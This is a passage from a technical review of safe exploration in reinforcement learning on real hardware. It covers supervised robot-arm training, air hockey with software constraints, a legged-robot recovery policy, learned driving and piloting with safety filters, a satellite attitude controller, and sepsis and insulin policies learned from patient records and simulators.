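### Arms that learn under supervision

The best evidence of learning on physical hardware comes from robot arms supervised by a person. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called HIL-SERL. An operator first records 20 to 30 demonstrations of a task. The arm then practises on its own, and an image classifier gives it a reward whenever it completes the task. If the arm gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover from, the operator takes over with a 3D mouse. The program learns from both its own attempts and the corrections, and the operator steps in less as it improves.

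The table compares some of the results with imitation learning from the same amount of human data.

| Task | Training on the robot | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
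| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |

All twelve policies together needed about 24 hours of training, so learning on a real arm is now practical for tasks of this kind.

Safety came from a low-level controller, which limited how hard the arm could push during tasks that involved contact, and from the operator, who handled the other risks. The program earned a reward only for completing the task and, where it had to grasp something, received a small penalty for using the gripper unnecessarily, so the reward did not enforce safety. Luo and colleagues say that training did not damage the delicate computer parts, and the computer started up after the robot had assembled it.

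The whipping task had less protection. The whip moves so fast that Luo and colleagues considered live corrections impractical, so they gave the program 30 demonstrations instead. For fast tasks, they also sent force commands directly to the arm, without the soft controller they used for assembly. They could accept this because the likely failure was a fallen tower, which takes a minute to rebuild.

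*ReF-HIL* (2026) also starts with 20 demonstrations and continues with human corrections, on five real-world tasks, including precise assembly and handling soft objects. It measures how often the robot succeeds alone, how quickly it works and what share of the steps a person controls. That share is a poor measure of safety, because an operator may step in to prevent damage to a part or to save time. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) still names safety risks and the cost of data as severe limits on learning with real robots.

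The company Physical Intelligence applied on-robot learning to a much larger model. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) pretrained a successor to π0.5 (one of the models tested in *ActSafeGuard*) on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robots. They then improved it on single tasks, in rounds, with a method called RECAP.

In each round the robot attempts the task many times, sometimes with human corrections, and each attempt is labeled a success or failure. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until the task is done. Suppose it predicts 100 steps, and ten steps later it predicts 120. The robot now seems further from finishing, so the program marks the actions in between as poor. If the prediction had dropped to 70, the program would have marked them as good. The main network then trains on all the data, with the mark as an extra input.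 When the robot is in use, the main network always receives the "good" mark.

On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

When a robot learns in batches, its policy doesn't change while it collects data, so developers can test each new version before they let it run. The review *Physical AI* (2026) lists this as an advantage. HIL-SERL, by contrast, sends updated policies to the arm throughout the training session, so the operator is the first to see what each one does. But testing between rounds doesn't make the rounds safe. A robot that knocked someone's arm and still folded the shirt well would earn the same reward as one that kept its distance, so something other than the reward has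 to protect people.

### The forecast of 2019

In 2019, Ray and colleagues predicted that training would shift towards the real world. This shift had not happened in general by 2024, when Tang and colleagues found that simulation was still the norm.

Ray and colleagues were partly right that simulation would be difficult, because people have been hard to simulate. The survey found fewer successes in tasks with people than in walking or handling objects. Most researchers responded by building a model of human behaviour and training against it, or by keeping the task simple. One group trained a robot to navigate among people in the real world, but the robot started with a policy already trained on recorded data. The difficulty has delayed applications more than it has led researchers to train outside simulation.

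The forecast was more accurate for arms that handle belts, cloth and tight-fitting parts. HIL-SERL and RECAP both trained on real hardware, on tasks where contact is hard to model. But both began with human demonstrations, and RECAP only refined a policy that could already do much of the task. Such systems still explore on the real machine, but they make far fewer wild movements than a policy trained from scratch.

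### Air hockey with limits in software

Liu and colleagues used hard constraints in software to protect a robot while it learned. A KUKA arm with seven joints holds a mallet and must hit a puck from a random starting position into the opponent's goal. The policy chooses a speed for each joint 50 times a second. ATACOM, described earlier, turns every output of the policy into a permitted movement and keeps the arm within 21 limits. Fourteen are the upper and lower position limits of the seven joints. Five keep the mallet at the right height and inside the edges of the table, and two keep higher parts of the arm from hitting the table.

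Training from scratch on the robot would have taken more than 100 hours, so Liu and colleagues trained the policy in simulation first. The table shows the results after they moved it to the robot.

| Policy | Shots that scored | Average puck speed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in simulation, tested in simulation | 87% | 0.92 m/s |
| Same policy on the real robot | 12% | 0.97 m/s |
| After 3,000 training episodes on the robot | 71% | 0.97 m/s |
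| Conventional planner on the real robot | 30% | 1.23 m/s |

The simulated puck speed comes from the first author's slides (Liu, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*). The learned policy's success rate in simulation is 86% in the slides and 87% in the paper, but its other two success rates match. Each evaluation on the robot used 100 shots, so the 71% success rate has a standard error of about 4.5 points, far smaller than the improvement.

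The policy lost most of its accuracy on the real table because a shot's direction has to be precise, and small errors in the simulated arm and puck were enough to change it. Uneven air flow on the real table also made the puck drift more on the right side. The learned policy adjusted to this during training, but the planner didn't and scored less often on that side.

Training on the robot took about 24 hours, or 29 seconds per episode. A second robot with a vacuum gripper put the puck back each time. Liu and colleagues used the first 100 episodes only to collect data, with which they corrected the program's estimates of how good each situation was. They then updated the policy after every episode. After 500 episodes it played worse than at the start, because the estimates from simulation were still inaccurate.

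That temporary decline is a good argument for keeping safety separate from the reward. ATACOM's limits don't depend on how well the policy plays. If the limits had been penalties in the reward, the same faulty estimates would have guided both the shots and the arm's distance from the table, and both could have got worse at the same time.

The evidence on how well the limits held is weaker than the evidence for the scores. Liu and colleagues report that the largest violation during the evaluations was close to zero, but that figure doesn't cover all 3,000 training episodes, where the exploration took place.

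In a separate simulation, they did count violations throughout training. When ATACOM had the correct model of the arm's speed, 0.1% of episodes broke at least one limit, mainly because ATACOM corrected the arm only 50 times a second and the motors didn't follow its commands perfectly. At that rate, the real robot would have had about three such episodes in 3,000. When the model overestimated the arm's top speed, violations generally increased, because ATACOM commanded corrections that the motors couldn't carry out. Underestimating the top speed was usually safer, but the arm hit the puck more slowly.

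Even a "hard" constraint will therefore be violated slightly at times on a real machine. The designer can allow for this by setting the limit slightly inside the true boundary. For a mallet on a table, a small margin may be enough. ATACOM also requires knowledge of the dynamics and constraints, which is reasonable to expect for a fixed arm.

A follow-up, *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), tested a modified ATACOM on three simulated tasks, including air hockey.

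### A legged robot with a recovery policy

An older experiment at Google used a backup controller. *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) describes a four-legged robot with two policies: a learner policy that attempts the task and a recovery policy that only steadies the robot. If the body drops too low or tilts too far, the recovery policy takes over. The program then predicts the robot's movement with an approximate model and returns control to the learner only when all the predicted states are safe.

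The learner also receives a penalty whenever it triggers the recovery policy. This penalty comes before a fall, so the learner doesn't have to fall to learn. In the CBF-RL experiment, a similar penalty stopped the policy from relying on its filter.

The robot learned three tasks.

| Task | Training | Time under the recovery policy | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking with little energy | From scratch on the robot | From 20% to nearly 0% | 0 |
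| Catwalk, with left and right feet close together | From scratch on the robot | Decreased | 0 |
| Balancing on two diagonal legs | Simulation, then the robot | From 82.5% to 67.5% | 4 |

In the catwalk task, the robot brought its feet to within 9 cm of each other, about 41% closer than normal. In the balancing task, it learned to make up to four jumps on two legs, compared with one for the policy trained only in simulation. At the end, the recovery policy was still in control about two thirds of the time, so the learner had little opportunity to practise.

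The robot's record of zero falls during learning depended on earlier preparation. Yang and colleagues at Google first adjusted the takeover threshold on the real robot, using a policy that acted at random. They don't say whether the robot fell during this adjustment. They also set parts of the switching rule by hand, and their theory ignored uncertainty about the environment.

The robot fell four times in the balancing task, so the task failed by the definition of a hard constraint. The falls did not stop the training, however, and the researchers reported the result as a success. Limiting falls saved repairs and resets, but a small number of falls was acceptable.

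### Other ways to protect people and equipment

Most projects that train on real robots combine several simple safeguards. HIL-SERL, for example, uses a soft impedance controller, which makes the arm behave as if a spring connected it to a target position set by the policy. If the policy put the target 10 cm below a circuit board, a stiff spring would press the arm down until something broke, so Luo and colleagues limit the targets the controller will follow.

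If the spring has a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and the target can be at most 1 cm from the arm, the steady push can't exceed 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, whatever action the policy outputs. Like the cap on insulin per hour, this limit is an explicit constraint.

A robot near people needs a speed limit as well as a force limit, because limiting the arm's steady push doesn't limit the energy it carries into an impact. If the moving part behaves like a mass of 5 kg, it carries 2.5 joules at 1 m/s but only 0.16 joules at 25 cm/s.

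A person with a stop button can respond to problems that nobody programmed the software to detect, but only if the robot moves slowly. Suppose the operator needs 0.7 seconds to notice a problem and press the button. An arm that moves at 5 cm/s travels 3.5 cm in that time, and one that moves at 1 m/s travels 70 cm. The operator can therefore stop a slow memory card insertion before the card is damaged, but cannot stop a whip in mid-swing.

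A fenced cell keeps people out of the robot's reach, and its gate usually has a switch that stops the robot when someone opens it. The policy can explore freely without endangering anyone, although the robot can still damage itself and whatever else is in the cell. A robot that drives around a building is much harder to fence in. Tang and colleagues note that the larger workspace makes safe exploration difficult for mobile robots with arms, and that most of them train in simulation.

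A fence stops protecting people when they have to go inside it to reset the task. If a robot drops a part out of reach, someone has to go in and pick it up, and a task with hundreds of attempts may need hundreds of visits. HIL-SERL resets the task with a scripted movement or has the operator do it by hand. The second robot in the air-hockey experiment saved labour and also removed the main reason for anyone to reach across the table. Tang and colleagues list automatic resets and safe exploration as the two things real-world learning needs to reduce human effort, and say most fields still lack them.

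A learned model of the world can add another check by predicting an action's result before the robot acts. *Physical AI* recommends this for screening out likely collisions and spills, but warns that a policy may exploit the model's errors. It concludes that these models cannot replace low-level controllers or independent safety mechanisms.

### Cheap and intolerable violations

The value of these safeguards depends on what a violation costs. Suppose a robot falls 400 times while it learns to walk. If each fall on a padded floor causes $5 of wear, the total is $2,000, and a penalty in the reward is enough. If each fall needs a $5,000 repair, the total is $2 million. Even an 81% reduction, which *STRIDE* achieved in simulation, would leave a bill of $380,000.

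Falls can be expensive for full-size humanoids. *SafeFall* (2025) describes the damage as catastrophic for sensors, motors and structural parts. In its system, one network detects when a fall has become unavoidable, and a second then takes control to spread the impact and protect the fragile parts. The researchers tested it on a real Unitree G1 and say that it allows more aggressive experiments. This protection could make exploration practical on robots that are now too fragile for it, but it would not protect a person the robot falls on.

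Limits on contact with people have to apply from the robot's first action, because a penalty can't prevent the first injury. Machinery law adds further requirements. Software that keeps a robot away from people isn't enough by itself. Liu and colleagues tested ATACOM in a simple simulation with ten obstacles that moved in a fixed pattern, at up to the robot's top speed. The robot reached its target without a collision in 90% of trials when it knew exactly how fast the obstacles were moving. The figure fell to 64% when it estimated their speed from noisy positions, and to 34% when it treated them as stationary. Some of the failures may have been delays rather than collisions, but Liu and colleagues report collisions even with exact speeds, when several obstacles closed in and left no safe movement.

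People in a crowded room could trap a robot in the same way. A robot that learns there should therefore be slow and soft enough not to injure anyone if its software fails to prevent a collision.

The table applies this to individual tasks. It assumes in every case that the robot learns on the real machine.

| Task | Likely violation while learning | What has to hold during training |
|---|---|---|
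| Flipping an object in a pan, no one in reach | Object lands on the floor | Only the arm's built-in limits |
| Inserting a memory card | Bent pins or a broken card | A cap on force |
| Small four-legged robot walking on mats | A fall | Nothing strict; a recovery policy saves time |
| Full-size humanoid walking | A fall that breaks the robot | Physical support or a protective fall |
| Air hockey with a powerful arm | Mallet driven into the table | Position and height limits at every step |
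| Folding laundry beside a person | The arm hits the person | Caps on speed and force at every step, and a way to stop |

A task can need constraints during training in one place but not in another, even with the same robot and policy. An arm that learns to fold laundry behind a fence can drop shirts and knock over the basket without hurting anyone. If it continues training in someone's living room, a child may walk up to it while it is trying a new movement.

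## Road and flight tests of learned driving and piloting

Writers on safe exploration often use the self-driving car as their example because a car on a public road encounters people who have not agreed to take part in an experiment. In 2018, one group let a car learn by trial and error on a real road, but the companies that now describe their training do the trial-and-error learning in simulators.

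### A car that learned on a private road

In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall, Hawke and colleagues at the British start-up Wayve describe what they call the first use of deep reinforcement learning on a full-sized car. The car was a Renault Twizy, a 500 kg electric two-seater, with a single camera on the roof. A neural network received the camera image, speed and steering angle, and output a new steering angle and a target speed. It started from random settings and had to learn to follow its lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road.

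A safety driver sat in the car and took control when it left its lane and could no longer recover, which ended the episode. An episode also ended if the car went faster than 10 km/h. The reward was the car's forward speed, so the total reward for an episode was the distance covered before the driver stepped in. Between episodes the driver steered the car back to the middle of the lane while the onboard computer updated the policy, which took about 25 seconds.

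The table shows the best result for each method.

| Policy | Training on the road | Interventions in the test | Distance per intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | None | 34 | 7 m |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | None | 11 | 23 m |
| Learned from raw images | 35 episodes, 299 m, 37 minutes | 1 | 143 m |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 episodes, 196 m, 15 minutes | 0 | Whole route |

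The safety driver was the constraint in this experiment. Apart from the speed cut-off, no software prevented dangerous driving, and the reward contained no penalty for leaving the lane. When the driver intervened, the car lost only the reward it would have earned by driving on. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Kendall and colleagues used, this loss can't exceed the reward for about ten steps of driving at top speed, whether the car was heading for grass or a tree. The car repeatedly left its lane while learning, and the driver kept any of these errors from becoming a crash.

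The intervention was also the learning signal. Because it came before any crash, the car could learn without crashing. Google's legged robot similarly learned from a penalty for triggering its recovery policy.

This arrangement depended on low speed and an almost empty road. In 0.7 seconds, the reaction time in the earlier stop-button example, a car travels about 2 m at 10 km/h and 21 m at 110 km/h. The team also had to limit the random variation it added to the steering, because the driver could not anticipate a car that moved too erratically. When other drivers wanted to use the road, the team stopped the episode and removed it from the training.

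Kendall and colleagues point out that interventions also become rarer as the policy improves. A car that needs help every 143 m gets about 70 interventions to learn from per hour at 10 km/h, while one that needs help every 10,000 km gets one per 200 hours at 50 km/h. Like the accidents discussed earlier, interventions can become too rare to learn from, even though they don't require a crash.

### Self-play

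*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) gives the usual reason for using simulators: learning to drive takes far more experience than anyone can safely collect on real roads. In the largest published example, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple built a simulator called GIGAFLOW and trained a policy in it on 1.6 billion km of driving in under ten days. They put the cost at less than $5 per million km, or under $8,000 for the whole run.

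In self-play, a program learns by interacting with copies of itself. GIGAFLOW puts up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians on a map. One neural network controls them all and learns from what happens to each. The training uses no human driving data.

After 100 million steps of 0.3 seconds each, or nearly a year of continuous driving, the simulated cars still left their lanes and crashed in a test where several lanes merge into one. They merged reliably only after 100 billion steps, or about 950 years. Letting real cars make those mistakes would be too dangerous, and a real fleet could not practically supply that much driving.

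### How the simulators use collision penalties

GIGAFLOW penalises collisions, more heavily at high speed, as well as leaving the road, running red lights and uncomfortable braking. At the start of each episode, it draws new weights for these penalties for every simulated driver and gives them to the policy as an input. Some drivers are therefore penalised heavily for collisions and others very little, and the policy learns to drive in all the resulting styles.

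This partly solves the problem of choosing a penalty in advance, because Cusumano-Towner and colleagues could train once and then choose settings that prioritize safety, instead of retraining for every weight. The reckless drivers were also useful, because a cautious policy that had met only cautious drivers would be unprepared for others. The researchers also made up to 5% of drivers occasionally unable to see other vehicles, and made up to 10% brake hard at random moments.

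Discounting could still lead the policy to run a red light, because a long enough wait reduced the value of the arrival reward by more than the penalty for driving through. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues controlled the traffic lights in training, so they could easily fix this by keeping every red light to 10 seconds or less. The trained policy also waited at longer lights in tests.

Most driving is uneventful, so the program discards about 80% of the simulated experience and trains on the moments that turned out clearly better or worse than expected. Data from a fleet of real cars could be filtered the same way, but the cars would still have to drive the kilometres that were discarded.

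### How good the simulated drivers are

GIGAFLOW cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents when every driver had safety settings. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers. The comparison favours the policy, because all the surrounding traffic was driven by copies of it with safety settings, and the researchers had reduced the random disturbances used in training.

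A test with other traffic is more informative. In the Waymax benchmark, which starts from eight-second recorded scenes of real driving, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed every collision and judged that the policy was at fault in five, all of which it could have avoided. Most of the others happened because the benchmark's own traffic swerved into the car or because two road users already overlapped when the scene started. The scenes add up to 98 hours, so the policy had about one avoidable collision every 20 hours. The scenes may be harder than ordinary driving, but this rate is far higher than the one incident in 17.5 years found in traffic made up of copies of the policy.

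The policy also received the positions and speeds of nearby road users as numbers, so it never had to recognise a pedestrian in a camera image. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that they worked entirely in simulation and that nobody should draw conclusions about real roads before the policy has been transferred to them. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes an attempt to repeat the result with other software, as a step towards driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. Its policies did not reach GIGAFLOW's performance.

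Variety in the simulated roads matters a great deal. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares policies trained on different numbers of maps. The table gives each policy's at-fault collision rate in traffic that follows simple rules.

| Maps in training | Human driving data | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 42.8% |
| 100 | None | 28.9% |
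| 100 | 30 minutes | 16.8% |
| 100 | 3 hours | 21.8% |
| 1,000 | None | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | None | 3.2% |
| 50,000 | None | 3.8% |

Going from 10 maps to 10,000 cut the rate by more than 90%, but adding more maps beyond that made no clear difference. Half an hour of human driving helped a policy trained on 100 maps more than three hours did. A car that learned on a handful of real streets would presumably have the same weakness on a new street, where its collisions would be real.

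### Simulators built from recorded drives

A policy that steers by camera needs realistic images, which are hard to get from a recording. If the human driver stayed in the middle of the lane and the policy steers half a metre to the left, the recording contains no picture from that position. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), from the driver-assistance company comma.ai, describes two solutions. One shifts the recorded images to the new viewpoint, and the other uses a neural network, called a world model, to generate what the camera would see. Policies trained by either method learned to drive without hand-written driving rules, and the company tested them in a real driver-assistance system.

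The other road users in a simulation also have to react to the car. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares replaying a recording to stepping into a video in which the traffic does not respond to the car. If the car brakes for someone who cuts across three lanes, the replayed vehicle behind it keeps coming at its recorded speed. The robotaxi company therefore uses simulations in which the surrounding traffic responds, and says that this makes reinforcement learning possible.

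Companies disagree about how to prove that such a simulator is realistic. According to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Waabi gives its simulator a realism score of 99.7%, based on its own comparison of how a vehicle drives in the simulator and on the road. Waymo claims the highest realism to date on internal tests. Neither claim shows whether the simulator is good enough for safety. If a simulator is wrong in 0.3% of situations, and those include most of the ones that lead to crashes, a policy could do very well in it and still be dangerous.

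### What companies do with data from their fleets

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two learning loops. In the inner loop, the driving policy learns by reinforcement learning in the simulator. In the outer loop, a program called the Critic searches the fleet's driving on the road for poor behaviour. Waymo generates better alternatives, adds them to the training data, tests the retrained policy in the simulator, and releases it only after a safety review. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) mentions twelve acceptance criteria for major changes, including safety-relevant software updates.

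Waymo describes simulator tests and a review as conditions for release, and a policy that changed on the road would skip both. This suggests that its cars never change their own policy during a trip, though Waymo doesn't say so outright. The fleet's mistakes still become training data, and some of them may endanger people. Unlike the Twizy, the cars don't make these mistakes on purpose to find out what happens.

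Real driving alone could not replace the simulator. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles (about 320 million km) are a fifth of the distance GIGAFLOW simulated in one training run. Waymo still says that nothing can substitute for driverless experience on real roads, because it reveals situations that simulations miss.

The evidence on Tesla is second-hand. KOCPC's *How does Tesla achieve full self-driving?* (2025) reports on a conference talk by Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, about the company's use of simulation. Sawyer Merritt adds in a social-media summary that Tesla uses a simulator that generates eight camera views for testing, training and reinforcement learning. Engineers can insert a pedestrian or a car that cuts in, and can replay past failures to check whether a new version handles them.

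PlusAI, a developer of self-driving lorries, describes a similar division of labour in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Its simulated drivers train against each other, and engineers make the traffic harder, for example by having 60% of the drivers change lanes at the same moment. The company says its system's safety is moving beyond human capability, but gives no crash figures to support this.

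PlusAI and Waymo also check the trained policy's decisions on board the vehicle. PlusAI's planner proposes several paths, and a separate layer called Guardrails screens them for collisions and violations of other basic limits before the lorry follows one. Waymo's validation layer, which the company calls a "hard backstop", checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo says the layer is AI-based and draws on reinforcement learning. The layer has to predict such things as whether a cyclist will turn, so some of its checks may be wrong for the same reasons as the policy's decisions.

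### Learned pilots and the X-62A

Aircraft developers also began with simulation. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, wanted to test learned pilots in air combat and first held a simulated tournament, the AlphaDogfight Trials. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), a paper by one entrant, says the tournament was meant to reduce risk before a programme that would end with full-scale aircraft. The entrant's system learned several specialised policies and a rule for switching between them during a fight.

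The winning program beat an expert human pilot in 2020. Developers later uploaded an agent to the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, according to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024). The agent flew the aircraft on several flights against simulated opponents with simulated weapons, which exposed the aircraft to fewer dangers than a real fight would. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that VISTA can fly live engagements but does not cover real sensors or uncooperative opponents, and proposes a new simulated environment for faster experiments.

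The precautions for such flights resemble those in the Twizy, with more layers. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) analyses the safety of a proposed flight in which a neural network would control a wingman aircraft. A separate program would prevent collisions, and a human safety pilot on board would be the last line of defence. The plan required the team to simulate every scenario before flying it and to keep extra distance between the aircraft so that a pilot had time to recover. That distance has to be large because two jets approaching head-on, each at 250 m/s, get 350 m closer in the 0.7 seconds a pilot might need to react.

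Software can react faster than a human pilot. In a detailed simulation of the X-62A aircraft, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) added a safety filter to a controller trained by reinforcement learning. With suitable settings, the filter kept the simulated aircraft within its limits.

A filter of this kind has since flown on the real aircraft, but with human pilots giving the commands. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), software blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller to keep the X-62A safe. The software completed all 14 test points in a week of flights, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. Such a pilot is a fair stand-in for a learner that explores, since the filter must handle commands its designers would never choose. But a pilot has time to try only a few of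 the thousands of odd combinations a learner might try.

### A satellite that trained on the ground

Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) give the clearest account of how developers retrain a controller between tests. In *LeLaR*, they report what they call the first successful test in orbit of a learned attitude controller, the system that turns a satellite to face a given direction. The controller trained entirely in simulation and first turned the real satellite, the 4.2 kg InnoCube, on 30 October 2025, nine months after launch. Starting from a random orientation, it came within 1° of its target in 114 seconds and stayed there for the remaining four and a half minutes, as measured by the satellite's own gyroscope.

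The satellite InnoCube turns by speeding up or slowing down small wheels inside it. A faulty controller could make it spin fast enough to strain its antennas and disrupt communication and power. A separate program called the Safety Cage therefore limits the wheels and switches the controller off if the satellite turns faster than 20° per second. In the first test, the limit on wheel speed was at most 1,000 revolutions per minute, about 6% of both the wheels' top speed and the maximum allowed in the simulator.

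The first controller had trained without any limit on how fast the satellite could turn, so it risked triggering the shutdown on larger turns. Djebko and colleagues trained it further on the ground for a billion simulated steps and added this penalty:

$$p=5\sum_{k=1}^{3}\max\big(0,\ |\omega_k|-10\big)^2$$

Here $\omega_k$ is the rotation rate around axis $k$ in degrees per second. The penalty is zero below 10° per second. At 12° per second around one axis it is 20 points per step, and at 20° per second it is 500, while the reward for perfect pointing never exceeds 21. The penalty trains the controller to stay well away from the limit, and the Safety Cage enforces the limit whether or not the controller has learned to do so.

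Learning in orbit would have been impractical even if it had been safe. The controller makes one decision per second, so a billion steps would take about 32 years, and the operators allowed at most 15 minutes per test. The real wheels sometimes took up to 20 seconds to start, a delay that the simulated training had not included, but the controller still worked.

Djebko and colleagues also mention an earlier European project, the Hybrid Online Policy Adaptation Strategy. Its learned controller was meant to adjust a conventional one on the satellite OPS-SAT, but full control by the learned system was tested only in simulation and on the ground.

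### What would bring the strict requirement back

For all these vehicles, limits on the policy's real-world behaviour apply mainly to finished versions. That would change if a car adapted its driving on public roads. Suppose a car at 50 km/h tries braking later, 15 m before a pedestrian crossing. On a dry road it can brake at 7 m/s² and stop in 14 m. In the rain it can brake at only 4 m/s², so it needs 24 m and ends up on the crossing. The requirement to stop before the crossing would therefore have to hold from the first attempt.

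A company could also explore on the road without changing the software in its cars between approved updates. It might have the cars vary the gap they accept when they merge, then analyse the results in a data centre. If 1,000 cars each merge 100 times a day and try a smaller gap on 1% of merges, the fleet makes 1,000 experimental merges a day among drivers who are unaware of the experiment. Each of those merges would still need a safe minimum gap.

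Adaptation in flight would be most useful after damage, when the aircraft no longer behaves like the simulator. It would also be hardest to keep safe then, because the safety filter's model would be wrong too. A satellite like InnoCube can switch off its controller and tumble while it waits for its operators, since the panels on its long sides still collect enough power. An aircraft can't do that, and a driverless taxi that starts to explore in traffic has no human driver to take over.

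## Clinical trials and patient simulations

In medicine, exploring on the real system means giving a patient a treatment partly to find out what it does. Much medical research on reinforcement learning avoids this by using hospital records or simulated patients. A few teams have then treated people with a finished policy, and others have let a program keep learning while it treated patients.

### Sepsis treatment learned from records

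Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. In septic shock, fluids alone no longer maintain blood pressure, and doctors add drugs called vasopressors. *Artificial intelligence in health care* puts hospital mortality from septic shock above 40% and notes that doctors still debate the right balance between fluids and vasopressors. A program that searched for this balance by trial and error on patients would kill some of them.

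In 2018 Komorowski and colleagues used patient records to train a program called the AI Clinician. The records covered 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. The program divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, assigned each block to one of 750 states, and suggested doses of fluid and vasopressor. It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* reports that patients whose actual doses were closest to the program's suggestions survived most often.

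To learn a policy, the program needed only a record of what happened after each dose. To test it, the researchers had to know what would have happened to the same patients on different doses, which no record contains. Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate this. One form, importance sampling, gives each recorded patient a weight:

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_1(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

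Here $\pi_1$ is the probability that the new policy would have chosen the recorded dose, and $\pi_0$ is the probability that the doctors would have. Patients whose treatment resembled the new policy's get more weight. The weighted average of all outcomes is the estimated outcome under the new policy.

Suppose each patient stays for three days, or 18 blocks, and the new policy recommends one combination of doses in each block. A patient's record gets zero weight unless the doctors chose the recommended combination all 18 times. If the doctors have an 80% chance of matching the policy in each block, independently of the others, about 308 of the 17,083 patients are expected to keep a nonzero weight. At 50%, the expected number is 0.07. The records can therefore test a policy that mostly copies the doctors, but the AI Clinician was interesting because its doses differed from theirs.

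More records would increase the sample size but wouldn't supply missing information. Suppose 1,000 patients share one of the 750 states. Half are mildly ill, with a 10% risk of death, and half are severely ill, with a 50% risk. Doctors can see the difference at the bedside, but the records don't show it. Suppose also that the dose has no effect on survival, and doctors give the low dose to 400 of the mildly ill patients and 100 of the severely ill.

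| Dose | Mildly ill | Severely ill | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 100 | 90 | 18% |
| High | 100 | 400 | 210 | 42% |

A program trained on these records will wrongly estimate that the low dose saves lives. Importance sampling will produce the same error because it uses the same doses and deaths.

The link between survival and receiving the doses a policy recommends has the same weakness. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes another sepsis policy whose developers plotted mortality against the difference between recommended and actual doses. A policy that recommended no vasopressor for anyone would probably also look good on such a plot, because the patients who received none were the least ill.

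*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations* used 24 patient scenarios to examine how the AI Clinician's suggestions affect what doctors prescribe. This is useful to know before a trial, but only a trial could show whether patients would live longer. Even if the policy stayed fixed during the trial, patients would receive doses whose safety can't be confirmed from the records.

### Virtual patients and the price of a low

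Researchers have equations for blood glucose that are detailed enough to serve as virtual patients. Viroonluecha, Egea-Lopez and Santa (2022), in *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients*, trained insulin controllers on a simulator for three groups of patients. They reduced how often the program received readings and rewards, which suits insulin because it takes hours to act. Daskalaki, Diem and Mougiakakou (2016), in *Model-Free Machine Learning in Biomedicine*, gave their learner only two settings to adjust each day: the background insulin rate and the ratio of insulin to carbohydrate. A doctor could review two settings a day, but not the 288 doses from a pump that adjusts the dose every five minutes.

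In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained their policy on a virtual patient that was itself a neural network. They had trained this network on the records of 12,981 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, whose bodies respond poorly to insulin. In two tests on data from outside its training set, the network's glucose predictions were wrong by an average of 38 and 41 mg/dL, so a patient with a predicted reading of 100 could easily have an actual reading of 60.

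The reward for a glucose reading $b$, in mg/dL, was

$$r(b)=\begin{cases}-1 & b<70\\[4pt] 1-\dfrac{\min\{15.5,\ 10\,[1.509\,((\ln b)^{1.084}-5.381)]^2\}}{7.75} & b\ge 70\end{cases}$$

The version here moves one bracket, because the formula as printed gives −1 for every realistic reading. It produces these rewards:

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Reward |
|---|---|
| 40 | −1 |
| 69 | −1 |
| 70 | 0 |
| 112 | 1 |
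| 180 | 0 |
| 200 | −0.5 |
| 220 | −1 |

The reward function penalizes a glucose reading of 40, at which a patient may lose consciousness, no more than a reading of 69, or one of 220, which does little harm in a day. Suppose a small dose leaves glucose at 220, while a larger one brings it to 112 half the time and to 40 the other half. The larger dose has an average reward of 0, which is better than the smaller dose's −1. To counteract this, Wang and colleagues also trained the policy to stay close to the doses doctors had chosen.

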